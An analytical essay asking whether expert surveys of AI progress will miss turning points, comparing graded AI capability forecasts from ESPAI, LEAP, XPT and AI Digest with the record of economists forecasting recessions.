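# Whether expert surveys on AI progress will miss the turning points that matter

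## What counts as a turning point, and which surveys try to foresee one

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus had put a solution in 2035 (Häggström, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026).

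Surveys of AI progress ask specialists, or people with a good forecasting record, when AI systems will reach certain abilities and how likely this is by certain dates. Governments, companies and researchers use the answers to plan. Banks, ministries and international bodies similarly publish forecasts of economic growth several times a year. Those forecasts have a reputation for being accurate while the economy grows steadily and inaccurate when it changes direction. If AI surveys share that weakness, they will be least useful to the people who most need to prepare.

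### Three kinds of turning point

A turning point is a moment after which the earlier trend no longer holds. The counterpart in economics is a recession, a broad fall in activity that lasts more than a few months. In the United States, a committee of economists decides afterwards when each recession began and ended, so forecasts are fairly easy to grade. AI has no such committee, and two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a turning point occurred. The term can mean three different things.

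A jump is a sudden gain far larger than the past trend would have delivered in the same time. One candidate comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI ability by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. On 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record doubled in 18 days, but the old record had already stood for some time, and whether the gain counts as a jump depends on the earlier trend. Mythos delivered about four months of progress at once if horizons had been doubling every four months, but two years of progress if they had been doubling every two years, which would make the case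 for a jump much stronger.

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points a year. If it gains 30 points in a month and then goes back to 10 a year, that is a jump. If it starts to gain 20 points every year, that is a trend break, which is harder to spot because after three months the score is only 2.5 points higher than the old trend would have put it. A recession comes closest to a trend break, since growth turns negative, but the change seldom lasts. For AI, the evidence of a past break includes researchers' own impressions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 60% of researchers asked in 2023 said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half. This suggests that progress accelerated, but doesn't show when.

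A threshold crossing is the moment a system first does something that matters, whether or not the underlying trend changed. The Riemann proof is a clear, datable case. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a proof-checking language and its main library, certified the result one day after its release. The proof may not also mark a jump in mathematical ability, since the problem may have been easier than everyone had thought. Häggström finds little comfort in that explanation and cites the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who granted the point but added that radically better AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

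### Which turning points matter, and to whom

Dangerous capabilities concern governments, security teams and the AI companies themselves, which need safeguards in place before they release a model. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 73% of the researchers who rated the scenario were substantially or extremely concerned about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. One capable system is enough to cause harm, so the turning point is when a system first crosses the threshold of dangerous capability. Even if progress is smooth, people who misjudge where that threshold lies can be unprepared when a system crosses it.

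AI that automates AI research matters to the same people for another reason: it could change the pace of all later progress. Grace and colleagues gave their respondents the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements feed back into further improvements, and within five years technological progress could be more than ten times faster. No forecaster has had to deal with a trend break that large. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses one threshold on the way to automated research, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

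Large economic effects matter to workers, employers, finance ministries and central banks. These effects depend on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from roughly 4% in November 2024.

These three need not happen at the same time. A model could find serious security flaws in a year when employment figures show nothing unusual, and a laboratory could automate much of its own research while most firms were still deciding what to buy. There are arguments for expecting some of them to happen close together. Häggström thinks mathematical ability has much in common with competence at AI research, so he takes the Riemann proof as a sign that the automation of AI research may be months away. His argument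 is reasonable, but it rests on a correlation between two abilities, and a forecaster could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### Probabilities, median dates and the log score

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as 20% by the end of 2030, while a plain prediction gives only whether it will happen. For an event with no fixed date, a forecaster can spread the probability over many years. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

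A median date is easy to misread as a prediction that the event will happen around then, because it doesn't show how likely much earlier or later dates are. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In one snapshot, with 14 forecasters, the median was December 2033, but the forecast gave a 39.3% chance to a date before 2030 and a 7.4% chance to a date after 2070.

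The forecast of "the median expert" in a group is the middle value of the experts' own medians, so it leaves out both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. Across the questions on which forecasters could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within each forecaster's own answer and 51% to disagreement between forecasters.

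The log score grades a probability forecast once the outcome is clear. It is a penalty, so lower is better:

penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance receives a penalty of 0.69, one who gave it 10% receives 2.30, and one who gave it 1% receives 4.61. The penalty is infinite for a forecaster who ruled it out. If the event does not happen, the penalty depends on the probability the forecaster gave to it not happening, so a 10% forecast receives a penalty of −ln(0.9), or about 0.11.

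Suppose forecasters give yearly probabilities for an event that occurs in only one of ten years. A forecaster who says 1% every year receives a penalty of about 0.01 in each quiet year and 4.61 in the year of the event, for a total of 4.70. Saying 10% every year gives a total of 3.25, and saying 50% gives 6.93, the worst of the three. The score therefore penalizes both missing a turning point and giving high probabilities every year, but the total doesn't show which error produced it.

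It also rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper. Under such a rule, forecasters cannot improve their expected score by herding, that is, by shifting their forecasts from what they believe towards what others say.

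### Who makes the forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It put very similar questions to researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, choosing people who had recently published at leading AI venues. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected 20,066 email addresses that worked or appeared to work, offered participants $50, and received answers from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%. Respondents estimate when 39 tasks will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the job within a year if it chose to. Each person sees only four of the tasks, so each task draws about 250 estimates. Respondents also estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI), and when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation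 ("full automation of labor", or FAOL). They are told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues concede that the respondents are experts in AI research who may have no particular skill at forecasting.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, started it in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues report answers from 339 experts in the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, generalists recruited for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Questions range from benchmark scores to electricity use, with written rules for deciding the outcome, and rewards are based on proper scoring rules. Staff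 of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. Reweighting brings their share back to 16%, but it cannot recover what those who didn't answer knew about unreleased models. Some of the biggest questions also lack an outside judge. For example, the outcome of LEAP's question on artificial general intelligence depends on whether more than half the panel will agree that it exists.

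The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) once, in 2022. Its 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity's survival, then debated their reasons and tried to persuade one another. One of the AI questions was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030, 2050 and 2100, but only 12 to 15 experts answered it. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts predate a large change in public awareness of AI.

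AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey that anyone can join. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, helped write the questions. Its invitation to take part, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, lists questions on benchmark scores, company revenues, "uplift" (how much AI speeds up human work) and public opinion. All questions are optional. The 2025 round had 413 ranked forecasters, and the 2026 round closed on 25 January. The combined forecast is the median of everyone's medians. Most of the questions concern events less than a year away, so they can be graded quickly but give little information about slower changes.

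Metaculus is an open forecasting site, not a survey, and nobody draws a sample of respondents. Users write the questions, anyone may answer, and forecasters can change their forecasts at any time while a question is open. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a yes-or-no question written by a user, attracted 230 forecasters, compared with 14 for the similar question about dates. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users don't update their old forecasts, so the displayed forecast can lag behind what the same people would say if asked again.

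### Three tests of a forecast

The most direct test is to check what probability forecasters gave an event before it happened. A single event settles little, because things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Anyone who lists turning points afterwards will tend to pick surprises, and forecasters always look bad on surprises. A fair test therefore also includes the questions on which nothing much happened.

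Surveys can also be tested on how quickly forecasters revise once evidence arrives. In LEAP's survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR's result for Mythos, dated 8 May, came within twenty minutes of that figure with more than seven months to go. A panel that revised promptly would raise its year-end forecast in one large step at the next opportunity, while a slower one would raise it gradually over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes tracking such revisions as the main promise of a repeated panel, since following the same individuals may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. Even LEAP allows this only occasionally, because it asks new questions in most months. It took nine months to repeat its question about AI's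 overall impact on society. ESPAI left six years between its first two rounds, and the XPT's forecasts cannot be revised.

The remaining test counts false alarms, which are events that forecasters gave a high probability but that did not happen by the forecast date. How high the probability must be depends on the decision someone has to make. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so a 10% forecast is already an alarm for that decision. If the forecasts are sound, nine out of ten such alarms should be false, so only a higher rate counts against them. False alarms in long-range surveys take years to count. ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and that forecast will still be open at the end of 2026.

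## How economic forecasters have done at predicting recessions

Recession forecasts can be checked within a year or two, and researchers have decades of them to check, so they can count both missed recessions and false alarms. Much of the evidence comes from Consensus Forecasts, a publication based on a monthly survey in which prominent analysts predict how much a country's GDP (its total output) will grow this year and next. The consensus forecast is the mean of their predictions. Each calendar year has 24 consensus forecasts, one a month from January of the year before to December of the year itself.

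Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), has led much of the work of checking economic forecasts against outcomes. *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (Loungani, 2000) used data from 1989 to 1998 and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (Loungani, 2000) reported that analysts predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead and were too optimistic in 50 of the 60 cases.

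Loungani and Bharat Trehan gave a fuller timetable in a 2002 letter for the San Francisco Fed, covering 72 recessions in 63 countries. In April of the year before each recession, the consensus forecast for the recession year was growth in 70 of the 72 cases. The two exceptions were Russia and Ukraine in 1996, whose economies had been shrinking for years, so none of the consensus forecasts made that early predicted a downturn in a country that was still growing. By April of the recession year, the consensus was for output to fall in a little over a third of the cases, and by October in 50 of the 72.

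### The approach to 153 recessions

The largest of these studies, *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts a recession whenever a country's GDP fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years (12%). It counts a recession as predicted if the growth forecast was below zero. The table shows how many of the 153 recessions the private consensus and the IMF's own forecasts missed, and how many false alarms each gave in the other 1,153 country-years.

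| Date of forecast | Missed, consensus | Missed, IMF | False alarms, consensus | False alarms, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 14 |
| October, year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 11 |
| April, recession year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 24 |
| October, recession year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 27 |

Between April and October of the year before a recession, analysts lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but the average overestimate fell only from 5.9 percentage points to 4.8. In advanced economies, forecasts for a recession year started at about 3%, the same as for any other year. They began to fall around the middle of the year before and continued down in small steps until December of the recession year, when they were close to the actual figure, a fall of about 2%. The American forecasts for 2009 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The consensus in January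 2008 was for growth of about 3%, and over the next two years it gradually dropped to the actual figure, a fall of about 3%.

Because a recession can start in any month, Dovern and Jannsen (2015), in *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle*, dated recessions by quarter rather than by calendar year. They studied 19 advanced economies between 1990 and 2013. When recessions deep enough to make annual growth negative began, forecasters were overestimating growth by 3 to 4 percentage points. They started to correct this about three months later and made their largest corrections between six and twelve months after the start. After a year, they were still more than one percentage point too optimistic. This suggests that forecasters mostly react to recessions that have already begun.

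Forecasters were still poor at predicting recessions in advance during the global financial crisis. Ahir and Loungani (2014), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, found 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009, and the consensus had predicted none of them by September of the year before. In September 2009, when the scale of the crisis was plain, the consensus predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010 and was right about three. Forecasters did get better at recognising recessions during the year they occurred. Before 2008, the consensus had still missed 45 of 70 recessions by April of the recession year, compared with 24 of 83 from 2008 onwards, according to data from An and colleagues. But 40 of those 83 recessions fell in 2009, and it took no special skill to see by April 2009 that something was wrong, because the investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt seven months earlier.

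Official forecasters have done no better than private ones. The errors of the IMF and the consensus have a correlation above 0.9, and the small differences favour the consensus in most countries. Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting found that the IMF had predicted only four of the 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year before, though by the spring of the same year it was predicting 111 slumps (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Central bankers have missed downturns too. In late August 1990, a month into an American recession, the Federal Reserve's chairman Alan Greenspan told colleagues that anyone who thought one had already started was almost certainly wrong. Loungani suggests that private and official forecasters may rely on each other's work and on government forecasts. If so, their agreement adds little confidence, because they may share the same error.

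### Recoveries

Recoveries look easier to predict than recessions. Loungani and Trehan report that, across 26 industrialised countries, growth forecasts made in April of the year before a recovery averaged 2.1%, and actual growth was 2%. The equivalent forecasts for recession years were off by 3.5 percentage points.

Loungani (2002), in *Are Forecasts of Recovery Credible?*, traces forecasters' good record on recoveries to a working assumption that any recession will be over within a year, which is usually right. But in 1991, with Britain in recession, analysts expected growth of around 2% in 1992. The recession dragged on, and they recognised this only about halfway through 1992. Anyone who always predicts a normal year will get most recoveries right and every recession wrong, so the good record on recoveries is weak evidence of foresight. Dovern and Jannsen also found that analysts underestimated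 growth in recovery years by about half a percentage point on average.

### The recession that did not come

False alarms were rare in the consensus data, partly because the consensus rarely predicted recessions. In April of the year before the one being forecast, it predicted only 13 recessions, and eight of those predictions were wrong. By October of the forecast year, it predicted 151, of which 33 were wrong. An and colleagues note that many of these errors were forecasts of growth just below zero for years when growth turned out just above it.

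US forecasters then raised a much more public false alarm, recorded mainly in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Since 1968 the survey has asked for the probability that GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. In the *Second Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Philadelphia Fed, 2022), the mean probability for the current quarter rose from 14.8% to 19.6%. By the *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Philadelphia Fed, 2022), which had 38 respondents, the probabilities for the four quarters of 2023 were 47.2%, 49.4%, 46.1% and 43.5%. These were unusually high for the survey. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lahiri and Wang, 2006) found that from 1968 to 2004 the mean probability for a quarter three or four quarters ahead peaked at only about 30%.

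Yet the same forecasters' median predictions were for growth in every quarter of 2023 and 0.7% growth for the year. Someone who read only those figures would have expected a slow year without a recession and missed the risk of one. A median date for an AI milestone hides risk in the same way.

Other panels did predict a contraction in their central forecasts. The 16 participants in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022) expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 1% in the second half of 2023. CFO Dive reported that a December 2022 survey of 51 business economists also pointed to a mild recession. According to Fortune (2023), the consensus odds of a recession were 65% for most of 2023. The economist Jason Furman told The Ringer (2023) that forecasters basically never predict a recession, but that this time they had.

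GDP grew in all four quarters of 2023, and forecasters only gradually stopped expecting a recession. They raised their growth forecast for the year to 1.3% in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023). In the next round they lowered their estimate of the risk of a downturn in the current quarter but raised it to 39.3% for early 2024. In June the Livingston panel still expected a contraction in the second half, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Strengthen Their Projections for Real GDP Growth* (2023). By November, participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected 2.4% growth for 2023, GlobeSt (2023) reported.

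Later evaluations leave little doubt that the alarm was false. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses a statistical detector fitted to American data from 1947 to 2021 and finds that the probability of recession stayed at essentially zero from 2022 to 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024) adds that forecasters underestimated growth again in 2024, expecting 1.3% when it was on track for about 2.7%.

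The four probabilities from late 2022 receive a log-score penalty of 2.51 for 2023. A forecaster who gave each quarter a 14% chance of falling GDP, roughly the historical frequency, would have received 0.60. If GDP had fallen in the first two quarters, the penalties would have been 2.6 for the worried forecasters and 4.2 for the one relying on history. The false alarm therefore added about 1.9 to the penalty compared with relying on history, slightly more than the 1.6 or so that the same probabilities would have taken off it in a two-quarter recession.

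### Why a good forecaster misses most recessions

The rarity of recessions, rather than incompetence, explains much of why forecasters missed 148 of 153 of them. American GDP fell in about one quarter in seven between 1968 and 2004, and according to Dovern and Jannsen, the United States was in recession for about 14% of quarters between 1950 and 2014. We take one year in seven as the base rate, the frequency a forecaster starts from before looking at any news.

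Suppose a warning sign appears before 70% of recession years and 20% of other years. Over 70 years with ten recessions, it will appear before seven of the recession years and 12 of the other 60. Seven of the 19 warnings, or 37%, will therefore be followed by a recession. The sign is useful because it more than doubles the risk, but a well-calibrated forecaster who sees it will still say that a recession is unlikely. To push the probability above 50%, a sign has to be more than six times as common before recession years as before other years.

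A growth forecast is even less likely to turn negative. Let output grow by 3% in a normal year and fall by 2% in a recession, figures close to the averages for advanced economies. If p is the probability of a recession, the mean forecast is

expected growth = 3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

With no warning, the probability of a recession, p, is one in seven and the growth forecast is 2.3%. With the warning, the forecast is about 1.2%, and it drops below zero only when p exceeds 60%. Someone who always forecast 2.3% would be right on average, but would overestimate growth by 4.3 points in recession years and underestimate it by 0.7 points in other years. An and colleagues report an average error of 4.7 points for advanced economies in forecasts made in April of the year before a recession, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with no advance information would have done about as badly.

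That accounts for nearly all the early misses, and for a panel that in 2022 combined a near-50% risk of contraction with positive growth forecasts. It also means that a negative growth forecast is a poor test of whether somebody saw a recession coming. The stated probabilities are a better one. Lahiri and Wang compared the mean probability before quarters in which GDP fell with the mean before all other quarters:

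| Quarters ahead | Mean probability when GDP then fell | Mean probability when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 56% | 14% |
| One | 38% | 16% |
| Two | 26% | 17% |
| Three | 19% | 17% |
| Four | 18% | 18% |

The forecasts passed a calibration test at every horizon, which checks whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. But a year ahead, forecasters gave a contraction no higher a probability before actual contractions than before ordinary growth. A constant forecast of 14% would have had a slightly lower average squared error, although nobody could have known that exact frequency in advance. A forecaster can reasonably never go above 50%, but their probabilities should rise at least somewhat before a recession if useful information exists. Some did exist. *Forecasting Recessions* (Rudebusch and Williams, 2008) found that a simple model using the gap between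 long-term and short-term interest rates beat the survey three and four quarters ahead.

The base rate also does little to explain the misses late in the year. A rate of one in seven applies before anything is known about the year. By October, data for about half the year are available, yet the consensus forecast was still for growth in 35 of the 153 recession years. Some of these may have been near misses, since output fell by half a percent or less in 25 of the recessions. The 69 misses in April are harder to explain this way, because the average overestimate across all recessions was still two percentage points.

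The late failure may be partly due to how high a probability people require before they treat it as a warning. *Are We in a Recession?* (Scavette, 2014) compared the survey's current-quarter recession probabilities from 1968 to early 2014 with the official recession dates. On its figures, a warning threshold of 50% would have caught 17 of 29 recession quarters with five false alarms, while a threshold of 30% would have caught 26 with eleven false alarms. The lower threshold is better for anyone who loses more from an unexpected recession than from a needless precaution. Economists can find such a threshold because they have a few dozen past recession quarters to study. Nobody has a comparable list of AI turning points, so it is harder to say what probability should count as a warning.

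### Late data, unequal penalties and shocks

Forecasters often don't know the current state of the economy. The first estimate of American GDP appears about a month after a quarter ends, and statisticians keep revising it. The committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. These delays help explain why forecasters are slow in the first months of a recession, but they don't explain an error that persists into the autumn.

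Incentives may add to the problem. The economist Victor Zarnowitz argued that predicting a downturn is always unpopular and that predicting one too early can be expensive for forecasters and their clients. The private forecaster Gary Shilling said that "whistle-blowers are unemployable." If clients mainly judge forecasters on ordinary years, forecasters do best by forecasting as if no recession will come, which in the example above means saying 3% when they actually expect 2.3%. Dovern and Jannsen found some support for this. In ordinary expansions, forecasts up to a year ahead had no significant average error, which is consistent with forecasters aiming to be right in normal times. Further ahead, however, forecasters were too optimistic even about expansions.

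Two other facts suggest that penalties are not the main cause. IMF staff have no clients to lose, yet they miss the same recessions, although this is weaker evidence if they rely on private forecasts. Forecasters also miss booms, even though they seem unlikely to be punished for predicting prosperity. An and colleagues looked at 175 boom years, when growth was unusually fast, and found that even in December of the boom year the consensus growth forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. They take this as support for the view that forecasters lack information rather than incentive, but allow that people may also be slow to absorb both good and bad news. Loungani and Trehan suggest that forecasters may also prefer to keep their forecasts close to one another's.

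Some recessions may follow from events that nobody could have predicted. Loungani and Trehan thought the American recession of 2001 might be an example, because output might not have fallen without the attacks of 11 September. But the official dates put the start of the recession in the spring, before the attacks. A speaker at a 2005 IMF forum recalled a survey from March 2001 in which 95% of American economists said there would be no recession. Financial crises do not explain the wider record either. When An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the forecasts looked much the same.

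Another defence of forecasters is that their poor record is a by-product of good policy. A commentary at Econlib compares economists to structural engineers, saying that nobody wants engineers to be good at predicting collapses. If a central bank acts on every credible warning, the recessions that forecasters predict may never happen, and most of those that do happen will be ones they missed. This could be true of some past expansions, but it fits 2023 badly, because the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates to bring down inflation, and that policy was a large part of why forecasters expected a recession.

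## How forecasts of AI capabilities compare with what happened

Researchers have graded AI forecasts going back only to 2022, on a few dozen questions, whereas economists can check recession forecasts against decades of outcomes. When forecasting one year ahead, forecasters came fairly close on most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for AI systems. When forecasting three years ahead, they underestimated progress, and their largest errors were about when AI would solve famous problems in mathematics. They also overestimated some changes, mostly how quickly AI would affect ordinary work and public opinion.

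### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later graded the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and they expected faster progress than most people do. Half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most (73%) reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

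| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
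| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The SWE-bench forecast was 7 points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, which doubled the error to nearly 13 points. Even so, respondents had expected one-year gains of 27 to 38 points on the four benchmarks scored in percent, and the actual gains were 26 to 48 points.

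The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the reference figures on the form several weeks after the survey began, so anyone who answered after that had to foresee only 17 of the 39 points that FrontierMath scores gained. The SWE-bench forecast looks worse from the later starting point, because the median forecast implied a further gain of 16 points and models gained 9.

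The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), an update from May, reported that OpenAI's o4-mini, given 32 hours, had already passed the median human expert on five of the tasks.

Cybench is the benchmark that matters most to anyone worried about dangerous capabilities. Some respondents who explained their low forecasts thought the tasks were hard and had not extended the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests attracts scrutiny.

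Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own published risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (the ability to act without human control) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' combined log-score penalty was 2.15, slightly worse than the 2.08 for answering 50% each time. Three questions can't establish much, but the median forecast was lowest for the rating with the most at stake. According to Epoch AI, respondents reasonably doubted that models would devise new kinds of weapon, but they also doubted that models would give much practical help to people with only basic training, which GPT-5.2 seems to have done.

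Epoch AI found it most striking how far the survey's respondents underestimated revenue. The survey form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an out-of-date number for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure would give about $22 billion, so the bad data explain at most two-fifths of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was about 4.8 times in a year. Respondents overestimated public concern about AI, with a median forecast that was three times too high. Some respondents with very high forecasts had expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems.

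People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of results is therefore weak evidence about whose long-range timeline is better.

### Three years ahead

In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group of participants had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about gold-medal performance at the International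 Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each of the four questions is treated as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average log-score penalty is 1.55 and the superforecasters' is 2.60, against 0.69 for someone who answered 50% throughout. Both groups' probabilities were far too low. The misses are closer to one large shared error than to four independent ones, because the same improvement in language models drove all four results. Someone who misjudged how fast those models would improve between 2022 and 2025 would get all four questions wrong.

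The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but perhaps not because they knew more. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field happens to be moving quickly. On climate technology, experts again expected more progress than superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

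Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's full report, also found this. Neither group did better than simply forecasting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to its top sixth. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend.

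Those comparisons cover every subject in the tournament, so they don't show that extending a trend would have predicted Olympiad gold. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. As in the recession data, a rule that assumes existing patterns will continue scores well on average but fails when they change. Disappointingly, expert judgement and months of debate produced no measurable gain in accuracy over such rules.

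The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term dangers. A few remaining AI questions have 2030 deadlines. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP has collected forecasts only since mid-2025, but AI systems have already exceeded several of them. Todd (2026) gives a useful scorecard in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own forecasts with other members' and with the results.

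| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| The same, end of 2030 | 33% (median expert) | Already reached |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
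| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 (median expert) | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP collected forecasts of AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, so the experts' forecast for 2030 came true almost immediately. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

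A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the result less dramatic. The hard set had only 15 problems, so a small underlying change can move scores a lot. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth 6.7 points, so the experts' 14% amounted to about two problems and Todd's 53% would be eight. The experts' forecast was still too low, since they expected it to take five years to solve as many problems as one model soon did.

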